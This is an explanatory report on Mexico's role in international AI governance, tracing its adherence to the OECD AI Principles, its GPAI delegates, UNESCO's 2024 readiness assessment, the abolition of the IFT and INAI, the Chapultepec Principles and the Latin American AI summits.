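# Mexico in international AI governance: the OECD Principles, GPAI, UNESCO, the Latin American summits and the UN

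## What did Mexico accept in the OECD AI Principles, and what has it done in GPAI?

Mexico takes part in the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through agreements made since 2019. In May 2019 it adhered to the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income economies that Mexico joined in 1994. In June 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). In November 2021 it adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI with the other member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It has since joined a Latin American ministerial process on AI ethics and the UN's negotiations on digital cooperation.

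These are all non-binding instruments, or processes that produce them. The instruments are agreed texts that set out how governments should act, but they create no legal duty and carry no penalty. The OECD's Council, on which every member state sits, can pass Decisions, which bind the members, or Recommendations, which do not. The AI Principles are part of a Recommendation. A member adheres by joining in the adoption, and a non-member can ask to adhere later. Neither step requires a national legislature's approval, so the Mexican Senate, which has to approve treaties, did not have to vote on the Principles. Any pressure to follow them comes from the other adherents, who report on their policies to one another in committee, and from the OECD's secretariat, which collects and publishes what they report.

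Several Mexican bodies represent the country on AI abroad. The foreign ministry (SRE) handles the UN and nominated Mexico's experts to GPAI. The Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), a regulator independent of the president and created by a constitutional reform of June 2013, sent its commissioners to the OECD's AI meetings from 2018 (IFT, *Informe previo de Resultados de Gestión 2025*, 2025). Since Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024, the lead on AI has passed to the science ministry, Secihti, and a new digital transformation agency, the ATDT.

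### An early strategy that lost its sponsor

Mexico had an AI strategy before most countries did. The government of Enrique Peña Nieto launched it as IA-MX in March 2018. It drew on a report by two consultancies, Oxford Insights and C-Minds, with support from the British Embassy. The modest plan called for an AI subcommittee inside the federal commission for electronic government, a survey of uses and needs in industry, a public consultation on the consultants' recommendations, and a push for Mexican leadership at the OECD and in the D7, a group of digitally advanced governments. The subcommittee was also supposed to carry the work into the next administration.

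In November 2018 the same government issued a guide for analysing the impact of AI systems that federal agencies develop or use, listed in the OECD's policy database as *Los Principios y Guía de Análisis de Impacto para el Desarrollo*. The strategy lost its sponsor when Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office on 1 December. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*, argue that it never had a chance because Peña Nieto launched it at the end of his term, its emphasis was commercial, and the incoming government had a different political project. By 2024 they could no longer find the strategy document openly available on any official page, so they worked from a copy they had saved earlier.

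The new government made one attempt of its own. In May 2019, the month the OECD adopted its Principles, the undersecretariat for communications published the conclusions of a consultation on AI in telecommunications and broadcasting. The conclusions included a road map with named actors, an index of technological maturity and a mechanism for compensating people harmed by AI. The undersecretariat ceased to exist in August 2020, and Ricaurte and colleagues found that nobody had followed up on the work.

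### The OECD AI Principles

Mexico took part in the drafting through the IFT. In 2018 the OECD convened a group of experts to scope principles for trustworthy AI, and IFT commissioner Javier Juárez Mojica was a member from July 2018 to May 2019, according to a CV in Zhao's *Candidacy for the post of member of the Radio Regulations Board (RRB)* (2022), a note circulated within the International Telecommunication Union. After the group's first meeting, in September 2018, Juárez Mojica (2018) told the IFT's board what the Mexican side had pressed for. It wanted the principle on inclusive growth to deal openly with lost jobs and with the concentration of AI's benefits in a few hands. It said that workers needed training and that rules on auditing AI systems should specify who may look inside them and on what conditions, both to protect intellectual property and to keep audits from holding back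 innovation. It also wanted connected devices and smart cities mentioned as sources of data.

Juárez Mojica wrote that other members echoed most of these points. The final text covers inequality, skills and labour markets, and it contains no general right of audit. This is weak evidence of influence, because dozens of experts worked on the text and other countries were also concerned about jobs.

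The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. It has two halves. The five principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, and reduce inequalities.
- **Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** Developers and operators should respect the rule of law and keep safeguards such as human oversight.
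- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** A system should work properly throughout its life, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
- **Accountability.** Whoever builds or runs a system answers for its proper functioning, according to their role.

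The other half consists of five policy recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development; support the data, computing and other infrastructure that AI needs; adopt policies that let trustworthy systems move from the laboratory into use; build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and cooperate internationally. None of the five comes with a deadline, a spending target or a minimum standard, so a government could do very little on each and still be an adherent in good standing.

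The 42 original adherents were the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A few weeks later, in June 2019, G20 leaders, including Mexico's, endorsed AI principles that the OECD says were based on this text. OECD ministers adopted a revised version at their meeting of 2–3 May 2024, largely in response to generative AI. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing harm, and it gave more weight to misinformation, responsible business conduct and the environment.

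Between those dates the OECD turned to a standing working group of government delegates, AIGO, which has the same acronym as the 2018 expert group. AIGO reviews how adherents carry out the Recommendation. It relies largely on what governments choose to report, and Mexico's case shows that these reports can be far from accurate.

The OECD's policy navigator, a public database of AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, lists the *Mexican National AI Agenda* as a "National AI strategy" with the status "Active". In the entry, the responsible organisation is "IA2030Mx | Secretary of Economy", the annual budget is €120,000, and the answers to the questions on monitoring and evaluation are yes. IA2030Mx is a civil coalition that published the agenda in September 2020, and the government never adopted it. According to Ricaurte and colleagues, the only official backing came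 from one director general at the economy ministry, with some contributions from the SRE. No public body took responsibility for carrying out the agenda, and several people questioned its legitimacy as a national strategy because of its British Embassy funding.

The entry also mixes up two documents. Its five objectives, among them "to promote continuity through changing administration", closely match those of the IA-MX strategy of March 2018. But for implementation it points to the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), a multi-stakeholder group that Senator Alejandra Lagunes convened in 2023 and that wrote its own proposed agenda. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Mexico* lists that proposal separately. It is unclear how the error arose. Governments can supply entries themselves. For example, a national contact point added the text of the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial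 Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), and an OECD analyst updated it nine days later. If Mexico's entry was added the same way, the analyst may have had little to check it against. A reader who relied on the database would conclude that Mexico has a funded, monitored strategy, but UNESCO's 2024 assessment found no current strategy.

Oral reporting has a similar weakness. In June 2024 AIGO's delegates described recent policy in their countries, and IFT commissioner Arturo Robles Rovalo spoke for Mexico. His report on the meeting (Robles Rovalo 2024) lists four achievements: the creation of ANIA, ANIA's proposed agenda for 2024–2030, an AI regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) being developed with British help, and a bill for a federal AI law. He considered that these showed Mexico's commitment to the OECD Principles. But they do not amount to government policy, because ANIA was a senator's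 alliance, the agenda was that alliance's proposal, the sandbox was an unfinished pilot and the bill had not passed. Nor was the bill unusual, since Ricaurte and colleagues counted 43 AI initiatives before the two chambers of Congress by that August.

### GPAI and its merger with the OECD

GPAI's founders wanted to work on how to achieve the aims that the Principles set for governments. On 15 June 2020 fourteen countries and the European Union issued the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Mexico was the only Latin American country among them. The founders promised to support responsible AI in line with the OECD Recommendation and to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. Experts from industry, civil society, government and academia would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data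 governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the short term they would also look at uses of AI against COVID-19. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres of expertise in Montréal and Paris, later joined by one in Tokyo, provided administrative and research support.

For four years GPAI and the OECD's own AI committees operated in parallel, with overlapping members and subjects. In July 2024 they merged under the GPAI name at a meeting in New Delhi. GPAI (2024) set out the terms in a paper on the new partnership. They gave OECD members and GPAI countries equal standing and were meant to cut costs and duplication. The merged body had 44 member countries.

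Ministers sit on GPAI's Council, which gives general direction. The Plenary does most of the work. It meets twice a year, endorses reports, approves the work programme and decides on new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between those meetings. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* also lists the conditions for new members. They must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show an active role in advancing responsible AI at home and abroad, be able to nominate competent experts and pay €20,000 a year. Mexico adhered to the Recommendation in 2019, but it would have had more trouble documenting an active role in advancing responsible AI at home.

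### Mexico's experts and their verdict

The SRE nominated Mexico's experts to the four working groups for two terms, 2020–2022 and 2022–2024. Ana María Cetto coordinated them, and Ambassador Ulises Canchola helped organise forums where they could present their work in Mexico. Some of their work reached the ministry directly. Saiph Savage, a government-selected expert on the future of work, describes on the blog littlesaiph (2024) how students designed AI assistants to help people through the SRE's passport procedures.

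On 10 August 2024, weeks before Sheinbaum took office, several of these experts published the policy report *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*. Its nine authors are GPAI nominees or Mexican members of a feminist AI research network. They write in a personal capacity and declare that they have no party affiliation and received no funding for the report. The report draws on the experts' research for GPAI, but it is not a GPAI or SRE document.

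Ricaurte and colleagues make fourteen main recommendations, and addressed them in particular to the incoming president. The central demand is for a "sovereign" AI policy, by which they mean one that Mexican society defines by its own interests and priorities. In practice that would require a national strategy with an action plan that names the responsible institutions, budgets, indicators and means of redress. Several other recommendations are more concrete:

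- Open procurement of AI systems by public bodies, with continuous monitoring afterwards.
- Regulation of police and military uses, with safeguards against mass surveillance.
- Human rights analysis before, during and after the use of AI systems.
- Stronger data protection law, with dissuasive penalties.
- Public investment in computing capacity and data centres, and new research posts in universities and the public sector.
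- Labour protection for workers in the digital economy.

They also want the people most exposed to harm, such as indigenous communities, migrants and people with disabilities, to take part in all these decisions.

The nine experts describe Mexico as a significant participant in international forums that has no specific instrument at home to govern AI. They think the National AI Agenda failed because too few ministries took part and none was in charge. They give ANIA more credit for its working groups, but object that the groups at greatest risk of discrimination had no representation there. They add that ethical frameworks and self-regulation cannot by themselves ensure that AI serves the common good, which is a pointed comment on non-binding instruments from people the government itself had sent to GPAI. The experts have a stake in some of what they discuss, since they recommend that the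 government draw on the experience of experts in bodies like GPAI, and one of them, Salma Jalife, co-wrote a set of AI principles that the report reviews. But their main factual claim, that Mexico had no strategy in force, agrees with UNESCO's finding.

### The IFT's seat at the table

The SRE chose the experts, and the IFT's commissioners did the committee work. Robles Rovalo (2022) reports joining Mexico's delegation to the OECD's AI working group in May 2022, and a third commissioner, Díaz González (2023), represented the institute at the November 2023 session. In August 2024 the IFT attended the Latin American ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena, and Robles Rovalo (2024) reported on it to the board.

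The most detailed record of what such a delegate does is from the week of 11–15 November 2024, when the merged GPAI held its first plenary in Paris. Robles Rovalo (2024) attached the agenda to the trip report. About a third of the 21 items concerned draft documents or proposals, and most of the rest were updates or procedure. Delegates could approve a report on open-sourcing advanced AI models, subject to corrections by 6 December, and send comments by 4 December on a common format for reporting AI incidents. They also discussed an OECD index of AI, guidance for companies on due diligence, and the work programme for 2025. One hour was open only to member governments and the EU. Robles took part in the discussions of open-source models and the work programme, and otherwise mostly listened to updates.

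The report does not record what Mexico argued on any of these drafts. The closest it comes is a recommendation that the secretariat encourage more nominations of women, but the Spanish wording is impersonal, so it is unclear who made it. The benefits Robles Rovalo claims are a stronger standing for the IFT at the OECD and a collection of good practices on AI regulation.

Mexico did get a seat on the 2025 Steering Group. Its nominee was Juárez Mojica, by then the IFT's acting president, and the seat followed from his nomination as vice-chair of AIGO, a post that carries a place in GPAI's leadership. Fourteen member countries and the EU had put forward names, alongside the co-chairs from Serbia and Slovakia, and the list was on the agenda for approval.

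The report is confusing on this point because Robles also signs it as AIGO vice-chair. According to an earlier report (Robles Rovalo, 2023), Robles was already vice-chair in November 2023, when the group renewed the appointment for 2024, so Juárez Mojica's nomination was for 2025. Holding the post did not guarantee that Mexico had policy to report. Twelve delegations, including Brazil and Colombia, presented their AI policies at the 2023 meeting, but Mexico was not among them.

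### After the IFT

The IFT was already facing abolition when it gained the seat. In November 2024 Congress was passing a constitutional reform to eliminate it and several other autonomous bodies. In *Entrevista / Arturo Robles Rovalo* (Zúñiga, 2024), Robles argued that the institute's autonomy was the model that had worked best for Mexico and that the country's free trade agreement required it. A new telecommunications law followed in July 2025. Juárez Mojica was still presiding over the board on 24 September, according to its minutes (IFT, 2025), but a new regulator under the federal executive replaced the institute that October.

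Juárez Mojica's place on the Steering Group was for 2025 only, so it would have come up for renewal within weeks anyway. Mexico remains a member of GPAI, but it is unclear who took over its role there, as the OECD's public page on the partnership lists countries but not their delegates. The most likely candidates are Secihti and ATDT, the two bodies that now lead on AI in Mexico. In January 2026 they jointly presented a declaration of ethics and good practice. According to their *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), science minister Rosaura Ruiz described the declaration as a road map for policy decisions.

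Both also act abroad. Ruiz spoke at a UN regional meeting on AI that the SRE organised in July 2026, according to Secihti's *México impulsa una IA con enfoque humanista, ético y orientado al desarrollo* (2026). In September the ATDT's head, José Antonio Peña Merino, signed a memorandum with Spain on AI, supercomputing, connectivity and cybersecurity, which the Spanish ministry announced in *España y México sellan un acuerdo para estrechar la colaboración en IA* (2026). The ATDT seems the better fit for GPAI because it now handles telecommunications policy, but this is a guess. Either way, officials whom the president can dismiss at will have replaced commissioners who kept their posts when presidents changed, such as Juárez Mojica, who had followed the OECD's AI work since before the Principles existed.

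GPAI has remained active. Its ministers met in Belgrade in December 2024 and in Paris in early 2025. In Belgrade, GPAI (2024) issued a declaration reaffirming democracy, the rule of law and human rights as shared values. By the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, co-chaired by Singapore and Korea, Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) lists work on AI agents, live data on computing capacity and investment, a wider voluntary reporting scheme for companies that develop advanced AI, and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide, which GPAI is developing with non-member countries and organisations. The summary does not attribute positions to individual members, so it does not show what Mexico contributed.

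The due diligence guidance that Robles and the other delegates saw in draft at the November 2024 plenary came out in early 2026. It advises companies that supply, build or use AI on how to apply the OECD's AI Principles together with its rules for responsible business conduct. In April the economy ministry described the guidance to Mexican businesses in a bulletin from the Subsecretaría de Comercio Exterior (2026). The bulletin was produced by the Unidad de Inteligencia Económica Global, whose director general had backed the National AI Agenda six years earlier. The guidance is voluntary, like everything else Mexico has accepted from the OECD on AI.

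## What does UNESCO's Recommendation ask of Mexico, and what did its assessment find?

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, like the OECD text, is voluntary, but it covers many more subjects. Mexico approved it at UNESCO's General Conference on 23 November 2021. UNESCO's constitution still requires governments to put any such recommendation before their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done.

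### A wider text than the OECD's

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. Most of its ten principles, including fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability, overlap with the OECD's. Others go further, notably proportionality, which means that nobody should use an AI system beyond what a legitimate aim requires.

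The two texts differ most in their policy halves. The OECD's five recommendations to governments are mainly about building an AI economy that people can trust. UNESCO's Recommendation covers eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Carrying all of this out would involve a government's culture and health ministries as well as its technology agency. Some provisions are quite specific. Governments should set aside public money for gender programmes, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. But the policy half doesn't set any deadlines either.

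UNESCO published two tools to help governments apply the Recommendation. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws, society, science and education, economy and infrastructure for gaps. The ethical impact assessment covers a single AI system. Officials who plan to buy or build the system answer questions about whom it could affect, how it could harm them and what safeguards exist. Mexico already had a similar tool on paper, the federal impact guide of November 2018.

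Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican, headed UNESCO's work on the social and human sciences, which includes AI ethics. She wrote the foreword to Mexico's readiness assessment and presented the report in Mexico City. She did both as an international official, and UNESCO's staff may not take instructions from any government, so her work is not evidence of what the Mexican state wanted.

### A senator's request

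Senator Lagunes's alliance, ANIA, introduced itself in the Senate in April 2023 and asked UNESCO for technical help that June. The think tank Centro-i ran the assessment, with its director, Elena Estavillo, as lead expert. More than 250 people and organisations contributed after an open call, and 18 roundtables brought together legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous bodies, companies, academics and civil society. The result was UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). Ramos, Lagunes and Estavillo presented it in the Senate on 3 July, according to a UNESCO release (2024).

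Federal officials took part, and the acknowledgements thank the government for attending UNESCO's forums in Chile and Slovenia, and Lagunes and the ANIA team for making the report possible. But the federal executive had not asked for the diagnosis, and the main recommendation was a national strategy, which a senator cannot issue. This arrangement may have allowed a blunter report than a ministry would have commissioned, but no ministry had undertaken to respond to the findings, and nobody in government was responsible for acting on them. The timing was also poor, since the Senate's term had less than two months to run and the president's less than three.

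### What the assessment found

Besides the missing AI strategy, UNESCO found no real plan for digitalisation in general and no clear division of responsibility for AI among Mexico's authorities. The National Digital Strategy for 2021–2024 consisted mostly of guidelines on austerity and computer equipment within the federal administration, and it did not cover AI. The federal budget had no line for AI, and spending on information technology had fallen from 0.69% of the government's programmable spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023.

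Many of the report's numbers come from other organisations' indices. One is the Latin American AI Index (ILIA), compiled by Chile's national AI centre, which scores countries on infrastructure and skills, research and use of AI, and governance. In the 2023 edition, Mexico got 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. That score has three parts: whether a country has a strategy, whether it involves the public in making it, and whether an institution is in charge. For strategy alone, Mexico got 8.33, against an average of 35.41. Since 2.78 is a third of 8.33, Mexico probably scored zero on the other two parts. UNESCO is one of the index's backers, so its assessment and the index are not fully independent.

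Oxford Insights, the consultancy that had worked on Mexico's 2018 strategy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how well placed governments are to use AI. Mexico ranked 22nd of 35 OECD countries in 2017 and 68th of 193 countries in 2023. The two ranks are not comparable because the index covered more countries in 2023, but all 13 countries below Mexico in 2017 had overtaken it by then. Mexico's total score was 50.37 out of 100, against 63.7 for Brazil and 61.95 for Chile. It scored 68.49 for data and infrastructure, 39.55 for technology, and 43.08 for the government pillar, which covers strategic vision, regulation and digital capacity inside the state. UNESCO noted that Mexico's technology score was the third highest in Latin America.

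The best results were in access to information and privacy. The Center for Law and Democracy, which rates the quality of transparency laws, placed Mexico second of 138 countries, scoring it 136 out of 150. Practice was weaker than the law. Mexico ranked 31st of 195 countries in an inventory of official statistics but 81st for their openness, and UNESCO concluded that open government and open data were not yet a reality. On privacy, the law let people see, correct and delete their data and object to its use. But consent could be tacit, a person harmed by misuse had to prove it, and Congress had made no major changes to take account of AI.

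The assessment found that the digital trade chapter of Mexico's binding agreement with the United States and Canada limits governments' power to demand that companies disclose source code and algorithms. A Mexican regulator that wanted to apply UNESCO's transparency principle in full would have to work around this limit.

The report also covers society and the economy. Women were 32% of the 2023 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Mexico's 68 indigenous languages had very little presence online, which makes it hard to train AI systems that work in them. Mexico and Brazil together held 95% of the region's AI patents.

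UNESCO grouped its recommendations under four headings:

1. **Map the ecosystem.** Work out who develops, uses and is affected by AI.
2. **Assemble a legal framework.** Start from the rules that already apply, then adapt them or write new ones where necessary.
3. **Design the institutions.** Give government, universities, industry and civil society a part in decisions.
4. **Issue a national strategy.** It should cover cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and retraining, and infrastructure.

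### The end of INAI

The strengths in privacy and transparency depended heavily on INAI, an autonomous body that enforced data protection law and could order public authorities to release information. Congress abolished both INAI and the IFT in a constitutional reform published in December 2024. New transparency and data protection laws in March 2025 gave INAI's data protection work to a federal ministry, the Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. They gave federal appeals over access to information to Transparencia para el Pueblo, an office within that ministry.

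The government defended the reform as a way to save money and remove duplication, and the rights remain in the constitution. But someone who is refused information by one ministry now appeals to an office in another ministry under the same president. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes how the ministry that hears these appeals also coordinates and monitors the government's anti-corruption programme. The country report by BTI, the Bertelsmann foundation's index of political and economic change, links the dissolution of the oversight bodies and other reforms to a stronger executive and weaker institutional independence.

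In its assessment, UNESCO suggested building AI governance on the powers of INAI and the IFT, and listed the resilience of Mexico's autonomous bodies among the country's strengths. Mexico abolished both INAI and the IFT within about fifteen months of the launch, which undercuts more than one chapter of the assessment.

*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) describes INAI as extinct but still gives Mexico 100 out of 100 for the regulation of personal data. This is probably because the indicator checks whether a country has a data protection law, and Mexico does. The score therefore doesn't show that the protection UNESCO praised is intact.

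### ANIA's agenda

ANIA presented its own proposal, the National AI Agenda for 2024–2030, in May 2024, several weeks before the assessment came out. UNESCO's method had guided the work. According to Soto and colleagues, the agenda has eight policy recommendations with 56 actions, plus 29 recommendations on regulation. It covers rights, education and jobs, cybersecurity, gender and inclusion, infrastructure and data, and innovation. It includes a timetable and proposes regular reports to the Senate, ethics audits and further use of UNESCO's readiness assessment to measure progress.

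The agenda had no state budget and was not binding. Soto and colleagues describe it at some length but give Mexico zero for strategy, so they evidently did not count it as one. The OECD's database entry, *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*, contains little beyond the title and a note that nobody has evaluated the initiative. The same page lists a road map for the state of Guanajuato that uses UNESCO's work more directly. It turns UNESCO's ethics guidance into three successive phases: learning, deploying useful systems, and leading in ethical innovation.

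### The Chapultepec Principles

The federal executive issued its own statement on AI ethics, the *Principios de Chapultepec* (Secihti y ATDT, 2026), on 29 January 2026. Most of its ten principles have a close counterpart in the UNESCO text.

| Chapultepec principle | Closest part of the UNESCO text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI must expand rights, never reduce them | Human rights; fairness and non-discrimination | Puts deliberate disinformation under the same principle |
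| 2. Humans answer for every AI-assisted decision | Human oversight; accountability | Nothing specific on life-and-death decisions |
| 3. No automation of decisions that nobody can explain | Transparency and explainability | Stricter, as UNESCO lets the level of explanation vary with context |
| 4. Collective decisions on AI | Multi-stakeholder governance | Very close |
| 5. AI is valuable only if it brings well-being for everyone | Fair access to AI's benefits | Makes public value a test for government systems |
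| 6. Understand the effects before automating | Ethical impact assessment; sustainability | No method and no office in charge |
| 7. Strategic technology must meet national needs | No direct counterpart | Stresses autonomy, where UNESCO stresses cooperation |
| 8. Stronger education and knowledge | Awareness and literacy; education and research | Very close |
| 9. Respect for cultural and linguistic diversity | Diversity and inclusion; culture | Concentrates on indigenous languages |
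| 10. Data are a public good | Privacy; security; data policy | Nothing on a person's right to see or delete their data |

Principle 3 is the boldest. Taken literally, it would keep many machine-learning systems out of public decisions, because even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. But the text requires only that people can "reasonably understand" how a decision was made.

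The declaration has no principle of proportionality and does not address social scoring or mass surveillance, although Mexico's own GPAI experts had asked for safeguards against mass surveillance. Gender has its own policy area in the UNESCO text, but the declaration mentions it only as one example of historical inequality.

Secihti and ATDT cite neither UNESCO nor the OECD. The overlap could come from the Recommendation, but most AI ethics statements share these themes, so it does not show that the drafters were carrying out what Mexico approved in 2021. The principles are also not binding, so a ministry that ignored principle 6 and automated a benefit without studying the effects would break no rule. The two bodies call the principles "guiding in nature" and offer them as an ethical guide for public policy and regulation. There is no penalty, deadline, or office to which someone harmed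 by a government system could complain.

### A strategy without a budget

UNESCO put the missing strategy first among Mexico's gaps, and the country's scores in this area got worse before they improved. Its ILIA score for vision and institutions fell from 2.78 to zero in 2024, according to ILIA's *México* (2024), and Soto and colleagues gave it another zero in 2025. In the 2025 edition, Mexico received full marks for taking part in international organisations and zero for strategy, institutions and public involvement. In March 2026, *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, 2026) still listed the lack of a comprehensive strategy among the country's critical weaknesses.

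The government produced a National AI Plan the following month. In the 2026 index, published in October, Mexico has 52 points and is in the middle group of "adopters", according to El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It ranks eighth of 20 countries, as in 2025, well behind the leaders. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) gives Chile 71.4 points, Brazil 68.4 and Uruguay 67. Mexico had 47.03 points a year earlier, but the index changes its indicators between editions, so the five-point rise may not all be real progress.

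El Economista's column on the new edition, *México y la IA en el espejo, así nos ve la CEPAL* (2026), reports that the index now credits Mexico with a national strategy. Like Chile's and Uruguay's, the strategy has no budget of its own. Infrastructure, one of the four subjects UNESCO wanted a strategy to cover, remains limited. Mexico has 339 graphics processors for AI, while Brazil has about 15,200. Mexico also loses points in the index because nobody outside government took part in making AI policy. This lack of participation is hard to reconcile with the fourth Chapultepec principle, which the government had announced less than three months before the plan.

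The readiness index has moved the other way. Mexico ranked 77th of 195 governments in the 2025 edition, according to El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026). The article reports on a comparison of ten emerging economies by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Mexico scored 35 out of 100 for policy capacity, the lowest of the ten, while Brazil scored 88. These data predate the plan, so the next edition will be a fairer test of it. The think tank also listed Mexico as one of six countries in the comparison with activity in every category of AI policy that the OECD tracks. But Mexico's entries in the OECD database contain errors, so the low capacity score is probably the better guide.

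## What did the Latin American AI summits decide, and which did Mexico join?

Latin American and Caribbean governments began their own ministerial process on AI ethics in October 2023. They have held three summits, in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo, with technical and financial help from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Colombia held a separate summit in Cartagena, and other meetings in Madrid and Santiago covered some of the same topics. None of the resulting declarations is binding.

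Mexico's part is harder to establish at these summits than at the OECD or UNESCO, because the Santiago and Montevideo declarations do not list the countries that approved them and press reports often give only the number of countries.

| Meeting | Countries | Mexico's part |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, 23–24 October 2023 | 20 signatories | Signed; representative and rank unknown |
| Madrid, November 2023 | 12 signatories | Signed; representative and rank unknown |
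| Cartagena, 8–9 August 2024 | 17 on the declaration's list | An IFT commissioner spoke, but Mexico is not on the list |
| Montevideo, 3–4 October 2024 | 20 participants, unnamed | Unknown |
| Santiago (UN regional commission), 7–8 November 2024 | 22 member states | Attended under a senior ATDT official |
| Santo Domingo, 25–26 June 2026 | More than 20, unnamed | Unknown |
| Madrid (Ibero-American meeting), November 2026 | Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves | Unknown |

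The declarations' names are easy to confuse. Researchers issued a Montevideo Declaration on AI on 10 March 2023, a year and a half before the ministers' declaration of the same name. "Santiago Declaration" can mean the ministers' text on AI ethics of October 2023 or the one that the UN commission's digital conference adopted in November 2024. There are also two Madrid declarations, three years apart.

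### Santiago: a working group and a promised council

Chile's science ministry organised the first summit with UNESCO and CAF. Eighteen countries were present at the opening, according to La Región Hoy, and 20 signed. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists all 20, including Mexico. Aisén Etcheverry, the Chilean minister who led the negotiations, hoped the region could act as a bloc when the UN presented an AI governance proposal that December.

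In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments called for national AI policies and institutions based on human rights. Countries should take account of the UNESCO Recommendation and its two assessment tools when designing them. The governments prioritised monitoring AI's effects on workers, and they favoured sharing computing capacity and coordinating their positions abroad. They agreed only to start analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks.

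The text ends with more specific decisions. The countries approved a working group "with a view to" setting up an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They chose Chile to lead the group, asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each promised to name a focal point. They decided only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

In practice, Mexico therefore had to name a focal point and begin the legal analysis. It is unclear whether it did either. UNESCO's readiness assessment reviewed Mexican law, but Senator Lagunes had requested the assessment four months before the summit, so it was not a response to the declaration.

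It is also unclear who signed for Mexico. Radio Nuevo Mundo describes the participants only as ministers and officials in charge of digital and AI policy. In a later assessment, UNESCO thanked the Mexican government for attending a forum in Chile. This was probably the same event, since the summit took place alongside a UNESCO forum on AI ethics, but the acknowledgement doesn't show the delegate's rank.

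The ministers drew on the researchers' Montevideo text when they wrote that the region's people should take part in research and development, not just supply raw data or low-value manual labelling. They drew on it again when they complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. Mexico had less reason to complain than most other signatories, since it already belonged to the OECD and had helped found GPAI.

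### Madrid: a dialogue with Europe

A few weeks later Mexico signed a second declaration, this time with European governments. Spain, then holding the presidency of the EU's Council, promoted the text at a meeting of the European AI Alliance in Madrid. According to the Spanish trade site ESMARTCITY, the 12 signatories were five European countries (Spain, Germany, Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia) and seven Latin American ones (Mexico, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Panama, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay).

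The signatories promised to align their AI policies and regulations more closely before a summit in Colombia in 2025, through regular dialogue and the exchange of regulatory measures. They also promised to develop test environments for new systems, help small companies build trustworthy AI, and support AI in Spanish, Portuguese and the EU's other official languages.

The European signatories were about to get a binding AI Act, and the declaration covered their exchanges on its scope. Mexico had no AI law or strategy in force, so unless it planned to legislate, convergence could mean little more than learning what the Europeans were doing. It is unclear whether the regular dialogue ever took place.

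### Cartagena: present but not on the list

Colombia held the Cartagena summit of August 2024 on its own initiative, although the summit's declaration presented it as a step between Santiago and Montevideo. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la gobernanza, la construcción de ecosistemas* (2024), governments committed mostly to exchanging knowledge about infrastructure and computing, experience with AI in public services, and good practice in building models in Spanish and Portuguese with data from the region. They also agreed to train workers and students and to seek common positions in international forums, weeks before the UN's Global Digital Compact. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region.

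The declaration's first paragraph lists 17 countries represented by ministers and senior officials, and Mexico is not one of them. An analyst's entry in the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026) also gives 17 signatories.

A Mexican official did attend, however. Robles Rovalo, a commissioner at the regulator IFT, spoke on the first day about Mexico's progress in connectivity, telecommunications and data processing, and presented AIGO's work on algorithmic discrimination and the reporting of AI incidents. The agenda in *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, from Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC), lists the talk under ministerial interventions, although Robles Rovalo was not a minister.

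Mexico is most likely absent from the list because Robles Rovalo made the trip on behalf of the IFT, as he wrote in his report to its board. The president and the SRE are responsible for Mexico's foreign relations. A commissioner could share the regulator's experience, but would have needed the government's authority to accept a political declaration for the country. Robles Rovalo does not mention having such authority or signing anything.

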